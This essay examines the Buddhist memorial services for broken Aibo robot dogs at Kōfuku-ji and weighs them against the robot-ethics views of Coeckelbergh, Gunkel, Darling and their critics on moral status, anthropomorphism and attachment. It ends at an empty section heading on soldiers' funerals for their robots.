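# How robot ethicists judge funerals for robots: Coeckelbergh, Gunkel, Darling and Bryson on the Aibo rites

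## What happens at an Aibo funeral and what there is to judge

Aibo is a robot dog that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006 and has sold in a new version since 2018. It walks, wags its tail and changes its behaviour as it learns from the people around it. Since 2015 Kōfuku-ji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, has held memorial services for Aibos that no longer work. A priest burns incense and chants to send off the robots' souls, and a repair firm then takes the robots apart for components. The service is a *kuyō*, a memorial rite that Japanese people hold for the dead and for objects such as worn needles and dolls. English news reports usually call it a funeral.

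An Aibo funeral only partly resembles a pet's burial by grieving owners. Several details of the service are relevant to whether the rite is a fitting response to a broken machine or a mistake about what a machine is.

### How the services began

Sony released the first Aibo in June 1999 at 250,000 yen, then more than $2,000. The first 3,000 units sold out in twenty minutes, and Sony sold more than 150,000 before discontinuing it in 2006, as Suzuki reported in *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (2015). Sony ran a repair service, the "AIBO Clinic", until March 2014. After that, it no longer repaired Aibos that broke down. Hideko Mori, then 70, whose Aibo stopped working that May, told Suzuki she had never thought there was a limit to its life.

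Sony's engineers programmed four stages of development into Aibo, from infancy to adulthood. They considered adding a death but decided that this would be a bad idea in an entertainment product. The anthropologists White and Katsuno (2021) recount this in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* and observe that owners added death as a fifth stage themselves when the robots' bodies began to fail.

Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, had founded a company called A-Fun to repair Sony devices that were out of warranty. Nobody there had worked on Aibo when the first request came in, and the firm had no parts or plans. That repair took four months. Word spread, and A-Fun had repaired 400 of the robots by the time Satō (2016) wrote *Remembering AIBO*. Sony had stopped making components, so A-Fun had to take them from other Aibos. It bought old units at internet auctions until owners began to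 donate theirs. The staff called these robots "donor bodies" and hesitated to cut up things people had treasured. Norimatsu told Satō that they wanted to show the robots respect and pray for their souls before dismantling them.

The immediate reason for the rite was that a workshop needed to dismantle Aibos for parts, and its staff felt uneasy about doing so. Owners were distressed too, which is why the workshop had customers. In *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」* (2025), a column on the principles of repair, Norimatsu recalls owners' dismay that an Aibo they had thought immortal was going to die.

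Accounts differ on how the firm found its priest, Bungen Ōi. Satō credits an A-Fun engineer who lived near the temple, while White and Katsuno write that Norimatsu heard Ōi talking on local radio. Ōi, a radio hobbyist in his youth, liked the idea. The first service took place in January 2015, for 17 robots according to Satō and for 19 according to the caption of a news photograph in Suzuki's article. The temple now holds a service once it has about a hundred robots. By the sixth service, in April 2018, A-Fun had held funerals for about 800 robots, Suzuki reported in *Fido funeral* (2018).

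### The service of April 2018

White attended that sixth service, and his article with Katsuno gives the fullest account of such a service. They count 109 robots, while Suzuki counts 114. The Aibos stood side by side on a long, three-tiered altar under white linen, facing the priest and about fifty people. Each wore a tag recording where it came from and the family it had belonged to. At the early services Ōi had set out fruit and flowers, as for any Buddhist rite. Later he brought pliers, wire cutters and circuit testers because he thought they might suit the robots better.

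Ōi opened by chanting rapidly from the Lotus Sutra, the most revered scripture of the Nichiren school in which he trained, to comfort the robots' spirits. He then moved down the row waving a set of prayer beads, and with this step he freed the spirits from their mechanical bodies. Next he sat and read an *ekōmon*, a prayer that transfers the merit of the service to the departed. He thanked the guests and spoke informally about what robots can teach people about life and Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening that his tradition finds in all things. The closing sutra came from Palro, a small humanoid robot, with two dog-like robots assisting. (At the fourth service A-Fun's engineers had gone further and programmed an Aibo to chant the sutras in Ōi's place. He told Satō, laughing, that the feat "astonished" him.)

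After the chanting, A-Fun's employees boxed the Aibos and sent them to the service centre, where their parts would go into other Aibos.

Those employees outnumbered the owners in the room. About fifty people were present, so there were at most two dozen owners for more than a hundred robots. *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) describes the ceremonies as closed to the public, with A-Fun's staff standing in for the families. Many owners take part only through a name tag and perhaps a letter. Any comfort they get comes largely from knowing that the service will happen.

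Visitors also give money to the temple, as is customary. Norimatsu and Ōi both deny that the ceremony exists for profit, and Ōi has scolded researchers for misunderstanding kuyō in this way. But Norimatsu says the services have helped his company and even helped persuade Sony to bring Aibo back in 2018. A rite can be sincere and also good for business, so an account of whom it serves should include the company.

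### What the participants believe

Nichiren priests usually take the *ekōmon*, a prayer, from fixed verses of the Lotus Sutra. Ōi wrote his own for the second service in 2015. It covers the industrial revolution, Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and Nobel's dynamite. It compares technology to a scalar, a quantity with size but no direction, which becomes a vector, for good or ill, in human hands. It then turns to doctrine, stating that "there is no difference between inanimate and animate objects." Ōi writes that people see a difference because their powers of observation are shallow. The prayer ends with the hope that this feeling of connection will reach Aibo, "and the spirit seemingly within the machine."

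White and Katsuno use "seemingly" to translate *aru de arō*, a phrase that leaves open whether Aibo has an animating spirit. The liturgy's author hedges at the point where the text comes closest to asserting that the robot has a soul.

Outside the service, Ōi told Suzuki in 2018 that "all things have a bit of soul", and he told Satō that Aibo is a machine without feelings that acts as a mirror for human emotions. The two remarks are reasonably consistent. If everything has a bit of soul, including sewing needles, then having some gives Aibo no special claim and doesn't imply that it can feel pain or miss its owner.

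Norimatsu's account is more practical. He wants to "return the souls to the owners and make the robot a machine", so that A-Fun can use the parts. On this understanding, the service removes whatever had made dismantling the robot feel wrong, rather than protecting the robot. Satō explains the older rites for objects in much the same way, saying that the soul departs and the owner can then dispose of the object without lingering attachment.

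Less is known about what the owners think. Some send letters with their robots, giving the dog's name and describing its life. "I feel relieved to know there will be a prayer for my AIBO," one wrote. Another asked A-Fun to help other Aibos and admitted to crying over the decision to say goodbye. Neither statement implies a belief about what goes on inside an Aibo, but two letters picked by a journalist cannot represent 800 donors.

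White and Katsuno conclude that people around the services cultivate a playful openness. Participants know the difference between a living thing and an artificial one, and they enjoy combining the two in the idea of a living robot. Ōi told them that play was one reason he and Norimatsu started the rite. Matsunaga, a technology consultant who had adopted companion robots early, said he thinks his possessions have spirit "because I want to think so". White and Katsuno think this playfulness goes beyond acting "as if" the robot were alive, and keeps open the possibility that it could be both artificial and alive. Their evidence comes mostly from priests, organisers, engineers and enthusiasts, who enjoy such puzzles, and a widow who posts her robot to Chiba may feel less playful about it.

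The best figures on ordinary owners predate the funerals and come from online Aibo forums. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 spontaneous postings, coding how people wrote about the robot. Of the group, 75 percent wrote about Aibo as a piece of technology, 49 percent about its life-like essences, 60 percent about its mental states and 59 percent about social rapport, such as companionship, with many people counted in more than one category. They seldom credited Aibo with moral standing, for instance by holding that it deserved respect, had rights or could be held to account. *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, a 2004 Christian Science Monitor article on the same research, puts the share who thought their Aibo had rights or could be blamed at under 10 percent.

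One owner in that article, Genie Boutchia of Massachusetts, combined these attitudes. She said she knew that her Aibo, Lila, had no feelings, but she still felt guilty when she played with her two newer robots, and she turned down a buyer who arrived with $850.

A few forum members went further when a television programme showed an Aibo going into the garbage. One wrote of "that poor puppy" and another compared the act to burying puppies in a bag. Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007), in *What is a human?*, take such posts as some initial evidence that people may value a robot for its own sake. But they also note that someone who objects to hitting a robot with a baseball bat may be thinking of its price, its owner's anger or what violence does to the person swinging the bat. The same doubt applies to tears at a donation. Forum members in the early 2000s were also enthusiasts with working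 robots, so their views may not carry over to Japanese owners parting with a broken one fifteen years later.

### Needles, dolls and "Japanese animism"

Aibo is one of many objects for which people in Japan have held memorial services, or *kuyō*. Services for worn-out sewing needles, *hari kuyō*, go back at least to the Edo period, which began in 1603. People have also held kuyō for "bride dolls", which some families offer after the loss of a child, and for dolls that new parents receive as a substitute body to protect a baby from harm. White and Katsuno add that these rites have never expressed a single shared Japanese view of objects, and some scholars link the growth of popular kuyō in the late twentieth century to temples' search for income.

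In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Gygi (2018) argues against explaining the Aibo services by an ancient belief, usually credited to Shinto, that spirits inhabit everything. He writes that historians know very little about early Shinto, and that much of the supposed animist tradition is the work of public intellectuals from the 1970s onward. The story also suits a government that likes to brand Japan as a robot kingdom. Gygi calls "techno-animism", the academic name for the idea, "a belief about belief", because it describes what outsiders think the Japanese think. He points out that Japanese companies widely consecrated their factory robots in the early 1980s, but stopped as the robots multiplied and lost their novelty. If the ceremonies had come from a belief that all things have spirits, they should have continued.

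Gygi proposes instead that people bring particular objects to life by particular means, such as the "eye-opening" ceremony that makes a statue a presence of the Buddha. Surprise also helps bring objects to life. He draws on fieldwork among Aibo owners by Akinori Kubo, who watched an Aibo walk up to a paper screen and push its head through. The owner ran to free it and put the act down to a reckless personality, where an engineer would have diagnosed a sensor fault. Yet these owners found their robots an "enigmatic existence" and did not attribute life itself (*inochi*) to them.

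Ōi, whose prayer praises a sensibility "particular to Japanese", would not entirely agree with Gygi. But if Gygi is right, whether the response is fitting is an open question for everyone, and an outsider cannot settle it by calling the rite a local custom based on a local metaphysics. Hsu, in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, likewise sees both general human psychology and Japanese attitudes to robots in the Aibo funerals.

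### Aibo in 2026

On 25 June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan once stocks ran out but continue repairs, replacement parts and sales in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). By late November Aibo had sold out and production had ended, ABC News reported in *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026).

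Owners who have to part with a newer Aibo can now donate it instead of giving it a funeral. Sony's "adoption program" repairs and upgrades donated robots and places them in hospitals and other facilities. One helps coax reluctant children into examinations at a medical school hospital in Kawasaki. The Sony official in charge told ABC News that owners feel as though they are sending off their own child. A-Fun's donors seem to feel much the same, but the robots in Sony's program stay in one piece and don't need a rite to release their souls.

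The 2018 model also makes it less clear what a robot's death would be. Its memories are stored on a cloud service, which Sony is keeping open, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Ära geet op en Enn* (2026). White and Katsuno cite a Sony executive who has suggested that the robot's "essence" is on the servers. If so, this Aibo need not die when its body breaks, and the event to mourn might be Sony shutting down the service.

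### What there is to judge

Judging the rite requires a few terms from moral philosophy. Something has *moral status* if it counts morally, so that others owe it some consideration. Some writers, including Friedman and colleagues, call this "moral standing". A *moral patient* is something that can be wronged, such as a dog. On most views, a parked car is not a moral patient, although a person who scratches it may wrong its owner. The car has at most *indirect moral status*, which means that people owe it certain treatment only for the sake of those it affects.

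*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human or animal qualities, such as feelings, to something that may lack them. Fink, Mubin and Kaplan (2011) compared 750 forum posts about the robot dog Aibo, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the iPad, and found considerably more anthropomorphic language about Aibo. But such language is weak evidence of what people believe. A-Fun's customers report that their Aibos have "aching joints", and some may mean this figuratively, as a driver might call a car thirsty.

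"Is an Aibo funeral a mistake?" runs together three questions, and the answers can come apart.

The rite might imply that Aibo is a moral patient with a claim to a farewell, that it has a soul in the thin sense in which a needle has one, or only that somebody loved it. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, the philosopher Sparrow (2002) argued that attachment to robot pets is sentimentality and breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately. This criticism applies to an owner who thinks Aibo loves her back. It applies less well to Boutchia, who gets the facts right and feels guilty anyway, and even less well to Ōi's hedged prayer. It also assumes that a robot's inner properties determine how people should treat it. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel dispute this with their relational approach, the view that moral status arises from how people relate to a thing.

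The rite relieves some owners and supplies A-Fun with parts. It may also strengthen or misdirect participants' sympathies, an effect that matters to Kate Darling, who has also written about soldiers' funerals for their robots. Knowing whether a ceremony rests on a false belief is not enough to tell whether it consoles people or harms them.

An Aibo funeral can be judged by its effects on others. The ethicist Peter Danielson complained to The Christian Science Monitor in 2004 about treating a piece of plastic that looks like a kitten better than a pig, which can feel. Joanna Bryson has made the fuller case against building robots to be moral patients or treating them as such. The services at Kōfuku-ji require little: some incense, a priest's time, and the effort of gathering robots that A-Fun will dismantle anyway. They would do more harm if they taught people that robots have claims that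 compete with those of humans and animals. The forum studies suggest that affection for an Aibo does not lead people to believe this, at least among the people who posted there.

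## Judging by the relationship: Coeckelbergh and Gunkel

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, and David Gunkel, who works on the philosophy of technology at Northern Illinois University, have spent more than a decade criticizing the kind of argument people usually make against Aibo funerals, that Aibo feels nothing and so nobody owes it a farewell. Neither seems to have written about these funerals, so their verdicts here are inferences from their writing on robots in general.

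### The properties approach

Coeckelbergh's name for the view that moral status depends on what a thing is, for example whether it can suffer, is the *properties approach*. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, present it as an inference in three steps, which come to this:

1. Anything with property P has moral status S.
2. This entity has P.
3. So this entity has S.

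For a dog, P might be the capacity to suffer. If that capacity is merely enough for moral status, a robot that cannot suffer might still qualify in some other way. The case against Aibo therefore needs a stronger first step, that suffering or some other property Aibo lacks is required for moral status. In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller (2021) gives the standard argument that robots have no rights because they do not meet the requirements for them.

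In his chapter for Loh and Loh's *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2023), Gunkel raises three doubts about the approach, two about step one and one about step two. First, philosophers have never agreed on which property matters, and some past choices look terrible. When Odysseus came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls, his society saw it as disposing of property, because only male heads of household counted. Kant's choice of reason left out animals. Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, chose the capacity to suffer, while Tom Regan chose being the "subject-of-a-life", a creature with wants and beliefs whose welfare matters to it. Second, philosophers disagree about how to define these properties. Gunkel cites Daniel Dennett, who concluded that nobody can build a computer that feels pain because nobody has settled what pain is. Third, feelings are internal, so an observer has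 to infer them from behaviour, which a programmer may have designed to mislead.

These doubts might matter for an octopus or some future robot, but they matter little for a 1999 Aibo, which neither reasons nor suffers on any usual definition and which A-Fun's engineers have taken apart by the hundred. Gunkel more or less concedes this. When people say that machines have no real mental life, he replies that this might be true of current systems and false of later ones. He told the Sentience Institute, in *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), that "our current technologies don't have interests". So he would not defend an Aibo funeral by suggesting that the robot might have suffered.

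### Response first, properties afterwards

Under the properties approach, people should first find out what a thing is and then decide how to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think people do the reverse: they meet something, respond to it as a someone or a something, and afterwards "find" the properties that justify their response. An Aibo owner names the robot and talks to it without first testing it for a mind, and then notices its moods. On this *relational approach*, the relationship produces both a thing's moral status and the properties that people see in it.

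Gunkel says experiments have confirmed the reversal. He cites Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people give computers a social standing similar to another person's, whatever they know about the machine's inner workings. The Aibo forums fit his account less well. Members often attributed mental states to their robot and described their rapport with it, but seldom credited it with moral standing. If a thing's moral status is whatever people give it in their dealings with it, most of the Aibos on those forums had very little.

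Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reach the relational approach by different routes. Gunkel starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when another person confronts us and we must respond before knowing what they are thinking. Levinas called this the "face" of the other, meaning the encounter itself, not the physical face. He had humans in mind, but Gunkel extends the idea to animals and machines. People have to keep renegotiating their response, because none is final. For Gunkel, then, an Aibo owner has to decide how to respond to this particular robot, which wagged its tail at her for ten years and no longer moves.

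Coeckelbergh is concerned less with the standing of machines than with how people's language, technology and social relations shape their judgements before they make them. Coeckelbergh (2014) observed that common sense sees robots "in general" as "mere machines". People can respond differently to a particular robot. In *Why Care About Robots?* (2018), he reports an experiment by Kate Darling in which people hesitated significantly more to strike a robot if they had heard its name or a lifelike backstory.

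### A funeral as something done with words

Since 2023 Coeckelbergh has argued that people partly create moral status by declaring it. He draws on J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances do things instead of describing them, as wedding vows make a marriage. John Searle gave such declarations a general form, "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money in trade. Judith Butler added that gestures can have the same effect and that people have to keep repeating them. Applying these ideas to moral status, Coeckelbergh argues that a declaration of human rights helps to make those rights a social fact, but that they mean little unless people keep acting on them in particular cases.

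An Aibo funeral meets most of the conditions for giving a robot a new status by declaration. The priest has the authority to conduct it, the guests recognise the form of the kuyō rite, and Kōfuku-ji has repeated it for hundreds of robots. In Searle's terms, the broken robot counts as one of the departed in the context of the service. The use of incense and prayer beads also helps confer this status, which fits Butler's account.

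*Is moral status done with words?* (2024), a reply to Coeckelbergh, argues that individual declarations of moral status will probably fail because they do not fit the conventions of moral talk. Announcing that a toaster has rights, for example, does not give it any. This objection only partly applies to the rites at Kōfuku-ji, since kuyō is an old convention. But people also hold kuyō for needles, and a needle service does not establish that anyone can wrong a needle. Participants in the Aibo rite may be declaring something less than moral status, perhaps only that the object served somebody and that throwing it out without thanks would be wrong.

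Arnold, Gould and colleagues (2021), in *Cybernetic Funeral Systems*, compare three robots at funerals: CARL, a screen on wheels through which a distant mourner can attend; Pepper, a humanoid that chanted sutras in monk's robes at a Tokyo trade convention; and Aibo, as the corpse. They use brackets to mark which parts of a situation work as a unit. They write a mourner steering CARL around the chapel as "[Human–Robot]–Funeral", because she experiences the funeral only through the machine. When a robot chants for dead Aibos, the formula no longer includes the human, and "human participation is reduced to observation". They call this a radical challenge to the belief that humans are exceptional and conclude that such rites position robots as "beings with much more than use-value".

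The service that White and Katsuno describe does not fit that formula well, since Ōi led it and left only the closing sutra to a robot. "Much more than use-value" is also an odd description of robots that were on the altar because A-Fun wanted their parts. The rite may add another kind of value, but it also makes it possible for A-Fun to use the parts. Arnold and colleagues describe where the rite places robots without arguing that they belong there.

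### Two Aibos

Suppose two identical Aibos fail in the same year with the same broken leg joint. One is named Koro. Its owner posts it to Chiba with a letter, A-Fun's staff tie on a tag with its family's name, and Ōi prays for it. The other's owner puts it out with the rubbish.

On the properties approach, the two robots have the same moral status because they have the same properties. If moral status requires the ability to suffer, neither robot has it, so the funeral does not benefit Koro and being sent away in a rubbish truck does not wrong the other Aibo. But Koro can still have indirect moral status because it matters to its owner. A courier who threw Koro away on the road to Chiba would wrong her. Müller proposes a similar "derived moral status" that comes from the human tendency to empathise with things.

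On the relational approach, the two robots differ, although no engineer could tell them apart. Koro has a place in a family and in a liturgy, and the discarded Aibo has neither. It is harder to say whether anyone wronged the discarded Aibo. If the relationship creates the status, this Aibo had no status to violate, and its owner's indifference was enough to justify discarding it. Gunkel could answer, with Levinas, that the discarded Aibo also confronted its owner, who failed to respond. The 2025 chapter supports this answer, since it holds that people are obliged to respond to a thing before they know what it is. But then people owed both Aibos the same response, because Sony built both to look and move like puppies. The approach no longer distinguishes the two robots, and the obligation again depends on a property they share.

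Gunkel and Coeckelbergh offer no rule for deciding whose relationship with a robot counts. A child may have loved the Aibo that a parent threw out. The forum members who pitied an Aibo on television had never seen it in person.

Soon after the prayers, A-Fun's staff box up Koro for parts. This need not be desecration, even if the rite has just conferred moral status on Koro. Surgeons remove organs from dead donors whose bodies must still be treated decently, and A-Fun's phrase "donor bodies" suggests that its staff see the comparison. On Coeckelbergh's account, Koro's status would last as long as people kept acting on it, for instance by handling the parts with care or telling the next owner where a leg came from. Little of that status would remain if they threw the leftover parts in a bin.

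Norimatsu's wish to turn the robot back into a machine suggests instead that the funeral ends a status. A declaration can do that, as a divorce decree does. On this reading, Koro acquired its standing over years of living with a family, and the funeral acknowledges that standing and then ends it, so nothing has to survive the dismantling. This fits the facts better than the idea that the rite confers a new status, because the staff were uneasy about cutting up the robots before there was a service and went ahead once there was one.

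### The charge of relativism

Müller reduces the relational approach to a short argument: if I feel responsible for something, it has moral status; I feel responsible for robots; so robots have moral status. He then applies the argument to pencils. He likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with respect, so by the same reasoning pencils have moral status, which is close to absurd. Even if a whole society worshipped pencils, its members could ask outsiders to respect their pencils and customs, but not to conclude that pencils have moral status. Müller adds that relativists cannot call any response to a robot wrong, including that of someone who says, "robots have no moral status for me".

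Other critics agree. Kęstutis Mosakas, whom Gunkel quotes at length in the Loh and Loh volume, doubts that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can avoid an extreme relativism in which no moral judgement is objectively true. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, wants robot ethics to be more relational, and mentions the Aibo funerals as a sign of how deeply people can become attached to robots. But she objects to basing ethics on how an entity appears to someone, because it may appear differently to someone else, and concepts such as dignity exist to protect every human life however others see it.

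In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that relativism need not mean that anything goes. They prefer the rhetorician Robert Scott's view of relativism, in which people have standards but must establish them together and keep renewing them. They also borrow Charles Ess's term "ethical pluralism" for shared norms that cultures interpret differently. Coeckelbergh adds that a status, once established, is a social fact that individuals cannot wish away, and that only some claims about moral status make sense within a given community.

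This answers Müller's example of the lone pencil-lover but not the society of pencil-worshippers, because that society's customs are also social facts. Coeckelbergh has accepted that his view may involve relativism between cultures, though not between individuals. Pluralism would help if there were a shared norm for judging a community's treatment of robots, but the chapter does not name one.

With these replies, a relational theorist could call some robot funerals mistaken. A company that buried a brand-new robot to launch a product would be staging a farewell to something nobody had known. If a man told his puzzled neighbours to shut their shops in mourning for his vacuum cleaner, his declaration would not bind them.

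The harder case is an owner who sends her Aibo to Kōfuku-ji convinced that it loved her and that its joints hurt. She has a relationship with the robot, and the temple has a settled custom. Gunkel could agree that she has her facts wrong, since he grants that today's machines have no interests. But he could not say that this error makes the funeral a mistake, because on his account facts about the robot do not settle its status. He also could not easily tell the owner of the discarded Aibo to have held a funeral for it.

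### The return of the properties

Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the relational approach is a properties approach in disguise, because a thing's properties determine how people relate to it. Abootaleb Safdari calls Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" and says it risks returning to the view it was meant to replace. Sven Nyholm grants that people probably respond first and attribute properties later, but he still thinks mental properties help determine which treatment is *appropriate*.

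Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties, but consider them as they appear to people within a relationship. Following Kant, they argue that people can never know what a thing is in itself, and that any claim about it is a projection after the fact. They then reverse Sætra's charge, arguing that the properties approach was a disguised relational approach all along.

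Sætra is surely right that people become attached to an Aibo more readily than to an iPad because it walks and wags its tail. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can accept that. Nyholm's point is more damaging, because their reply concerns the order in which people form beliefs, and he has already conceded that order. A response can come first without being appropriate. The appeal to Kant doesn't help either. If nobody can know what an Aibo is in itself, the same is true of a needle, so the argument gives no reason to mourn one more than the other.

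Later relational work still takes properties into account. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, extend the relational approach to companion chatbots and propose graduated moral consideration for AI systems, without claiming that any are conscious. One of their four principles is an assessment of the system's capabilities.

### What each would make of the rite

Gunkel would probably approve of the Aibo funerals. He told the Sentience Institute that anthropomorphism is "not a bug" but a feature of human social life, one that people should manage carefully rather than try to prohibit. He also mentioned Confucian scholars who write about robot *rites* instead of robot rights, shifting attention from what an individual has to what a community does. When the interviewer asked what that would look like in practice, he answered with general theory, but the services at Kōfuku-ji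 would have been a good example. They give owners a way to respond to a robot they cannot treat as a person and do not want to treat as scrap.

He might rely too heavily on Japan in defending them. His chapter in Loh and Loh quotes the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who writes that the Japanese word for life, *inochi*, covers manufactured things, so that people experience robots as living. But Gygi reports that the Aibo owners in Kubo's fieldwork did not attribute *inochi* to their robots. Gunkel himself warns against borrowing from other cultures to repair Western philosophy.

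Coeckelbergh would probably be more guarded. He would object to dismissing the rite on the grounds that Aibo is just a machine, because saying so also influences how people treat it. He would ask who is making the declaration at the temple and what they hope to achieve, and would therefore consider A-Fun's need for parts. He would probably find the funeral intelligible and acceptable where it takes place, without concluding that people elsewhere must treat Aibos as moral patients. He also has arguments about how such treatment affects the people involved, which do not depend on the robot's status.

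Coeckelbergh and Gunkel both move from how people confer status to whether they should. Gunkel cites the theologian Anne Foerst's remark that people ought to treat everyone as a person, but in practice may care more about a sick dog than about an earthquake that kills a million strangers. This helps explain how someone can grieve for an Aibo, but it does not show that the grief is proportionate.

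Coeckelbergh has addressed this gap by separating two versions of his view. On the weak version, people construct moral status as a social fact, but whether something really has it remains a further question. On the strong version, there is no further question. He doubts that the weak version is stable, because people have access to moral facts only through language. If the weak version holds, explaining how Kōfuku-ji gives an Aibo standing leaves open whether the temple should. If the strong version is right, the temple's success settles the matter, just as the custom that let Odysseus hang his slaves settled their moral status.

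## Judging by what mourning does to people: Darling

Kate Darling, who studies how people interact with robots at MIT, can judge an Aibo funeral without deciding whether Aibo has moral status. In *The New Breed* (2022, first published in 2021), she writes that robots suffer no differently than a kitchen blender. People feel for them anyway and mourn them when they break, and she thinks these feelings matter socially whatever the robot is.

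Unlike Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, Darling has answered a question about the funerals. In a 2021 interview, *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, the philosopher Evan Selinger told her that videos of Japanese owners grieving for their Aibos unsettle his students, though they are slow to condemn anyone. Darling replied that she often gets this reaction. She would like people to stop asking whether such attachments are "inherently wrong" and look for particular harms, such as whether a device like Aibo could take advantage of her elderly uncle.

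### Feeling for a machine

Darling became curious about these attachments after she bought a Pleo, a robot baby dinosaur, and told a friend to hold it up by the tail. A tilt sensor set off its motors, and the robot squirmed, whimpered and cried out until she asked the friend to put it down. She recounts in *Do we love robots more than animals?* that she then petted it to make it feel better, although she knew it felt nothing. A few years later, she and a friend, Hannes Gassert, asked people at a workshop to destroy several Pleos, but they balked.

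Refusing to smash an expensive toy in front of other people proves little, so Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal ran an experiment with a cheap one, the Hexbug Nano, which scuttles like an insect. They asked people to strike it with a mallet and measured how long they hesitated. Some participants had first heard a story that gave the toy a name and a character. People who scored high on empathic concern, the tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer, and the link was stronger among those who had heard the story. People should likewise hesitate more to take apart an Aibo that reaches A-Fun with a letter from its owner than an anonymous one.

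The way a robot shuts down can affect people even if it has no face. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students in Israel to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned and nodded as if it were following their work. A researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off. For half of them, the motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly inward, which the researchers had designed to look like falling asleep. Of the 20 students who saw the abrupt stop, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the slow one.

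The students had spent two minutes with the arm, and the researchers interviewed them immediately afterward. Someone who says that a machine looked as if it was dying may only be describing how it moved. But the experiment suggests that the way a robot shuts down affects how people react. Fourteen students commented on the slow shutdown and ten of them liked it, including one who said it calmed him. The students who saw it also rated the arm as more animate, at 3.09 on average against 2.68. A ceremony for an Aibo might likewise soothe the owner and make the robot seem more alive. Anyone who worries about owners' illusions would count the second effect against the ceremony.

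### The comparison with pets

Darling thinks people are too quick to compare robots with humans. If we see a robot as a substitute person, someone who mourns it seems to have forgotten what a friend is. She compares robots with animals instead, because both can sense, decide and act in ways that differ from ours, and people have always used some animals as tools and kept others as companions.

Darling expects attachments to robots to supplement human relationships, as attachments to pets do. When Americans began to treat dogs as part of the family, she told Selinger, some psychologists wrongly warned that too much involvement with pets would spoil people's capacity for warm relationships with each other and perhaps even stop them from having babies.

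In an essay that Darling quotes, Judith Donath argues that people play fetch with a dog because the dog likes it, and asks why anyone would play with a machine that likes nothing. One could ask the same about a funeral, since people who bury a dog with ceremony often feel they owe it to the dog. Darling answers that people already happily play fetch with robot dogs, and that a wagging tail seems to be reason enough for them.

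That explains the behaviour better than it justifies it. Darling partly concedes this. She thinks preferring a robot dinosaur to a living slug is inconsistent with the values people profess, and she hopes that noticing the inconsistency will lead them to treat animals better.

### The argument from cruelty

In 2011 Darling proposed legal protection for social robots, meaning robots designed to interact with people socially. She based the proposal on an argument of Kant's about animals. A man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn him a living breaches no duty to the dog, according to Kant, because the dog is incapable of judgement. But he damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he ought to exercise towards other people. Applied to robots, the argument goes like this:

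1. People who treat lifelike things cruelly become callous.
2. Callous people treat other humans worse.
3. So people have a reason not to treat lifelike robots cruelly, even if the robots feel nothing.

This would give robots indirect moral status, for the sake of the humans whom callous people might hurt.

The dog in Kant's example could feel pain, though. Kant thought that cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy with their suffering, and an Aibo does not suffer. His argument applies to Aibos only if ignoring a whimper from a loudspeaker weakens the same sympathy as ignoring a real one. The mallet experiment makes it plausible that people draw on the same sympathy in both cases, but it did not test whether that sympathy weakens.

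Darling acknowledges the lack of evidence. She told Max Kozlov, in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, that less empathic people are more likely to abuse animals, but that nobody knows whether abusing animals makes people less empathic. There is even less evidence about robots. She told Selinger that nineteenth-century campaigners for animals used this argument without "a shred of evidence", and that it caught on partly because people were ready to believe that the lower classes beat their animals and needed restraining. She now predicts that if societies protect some robots, it will be because violence against lifelike ones makes people uncomfortable, though she does not say that this would be the best reason.

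The argument would support funerals only if it also worked in reverse, so that tenderness towards a robot made people gentler. Darling reports that empathic people tend to be kind to robots, animals and humans, and cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino in which Americans who favoured animal rights also tended to favour more help for the poor. But these are correlations, and a woman who cries at both an Aibo's funeral and her neighbour's may have been kind already.

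Kant's argument also concerns cruelty, and putting a broken Aibo out with the rubbish is not obviously cruel. Another remark in the same lectures is more relevant to the temple services. Kant says that a dog that has served its master long and faithfully has something like merit, so when it can no longer serve, its master should look after it until it dies. An owner who has enjoyed an Aibo for ten years may feel something like gratitude, and the service lets her act on that feeling instead of stifling it. On this argument, whether a robot should get a funeral depends on its owner's feelings, and an owner who feels nothing for his dead Aibo can recycle it without stifling anything.

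Coeckelbergh builds on the Kantian argument by imagining a toy, Teddy Bear 2.0, that acts on its own and so gives a stronger illusion of life than an ordinary teddy bear. He leaves open whether such a robot has any moral status of its own. He argues that it has indirect moral status if other people would think worse of someone who mistreated it, if somebody is attached to it, if people benefit from playing or working with it, or if somebody seriously doubts that it is a mere thing.

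The argument from attachment fits the Aibo services best. It gives a courier a reason to handle Koro with care, and A-Fun's staff seem to have reasoned similarly. The point about play no longer applies once the robot stops working. The argument from doubt might help an owner who cannot quite rule out that the robot has some inner life, though Coeckelbergh says he does not see how a robot could have moral status in its own right.

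The appeal to attachment doesn't depend on evidence that people who are cruel to robots become cruel to others, because the owner's feelings matter however anyone behaves later. But it only gives other people a reason to treat her robot well, and gives her no reason to hold a funeral for it or to have become attached to it.

### Soldiers' funerals for their robots

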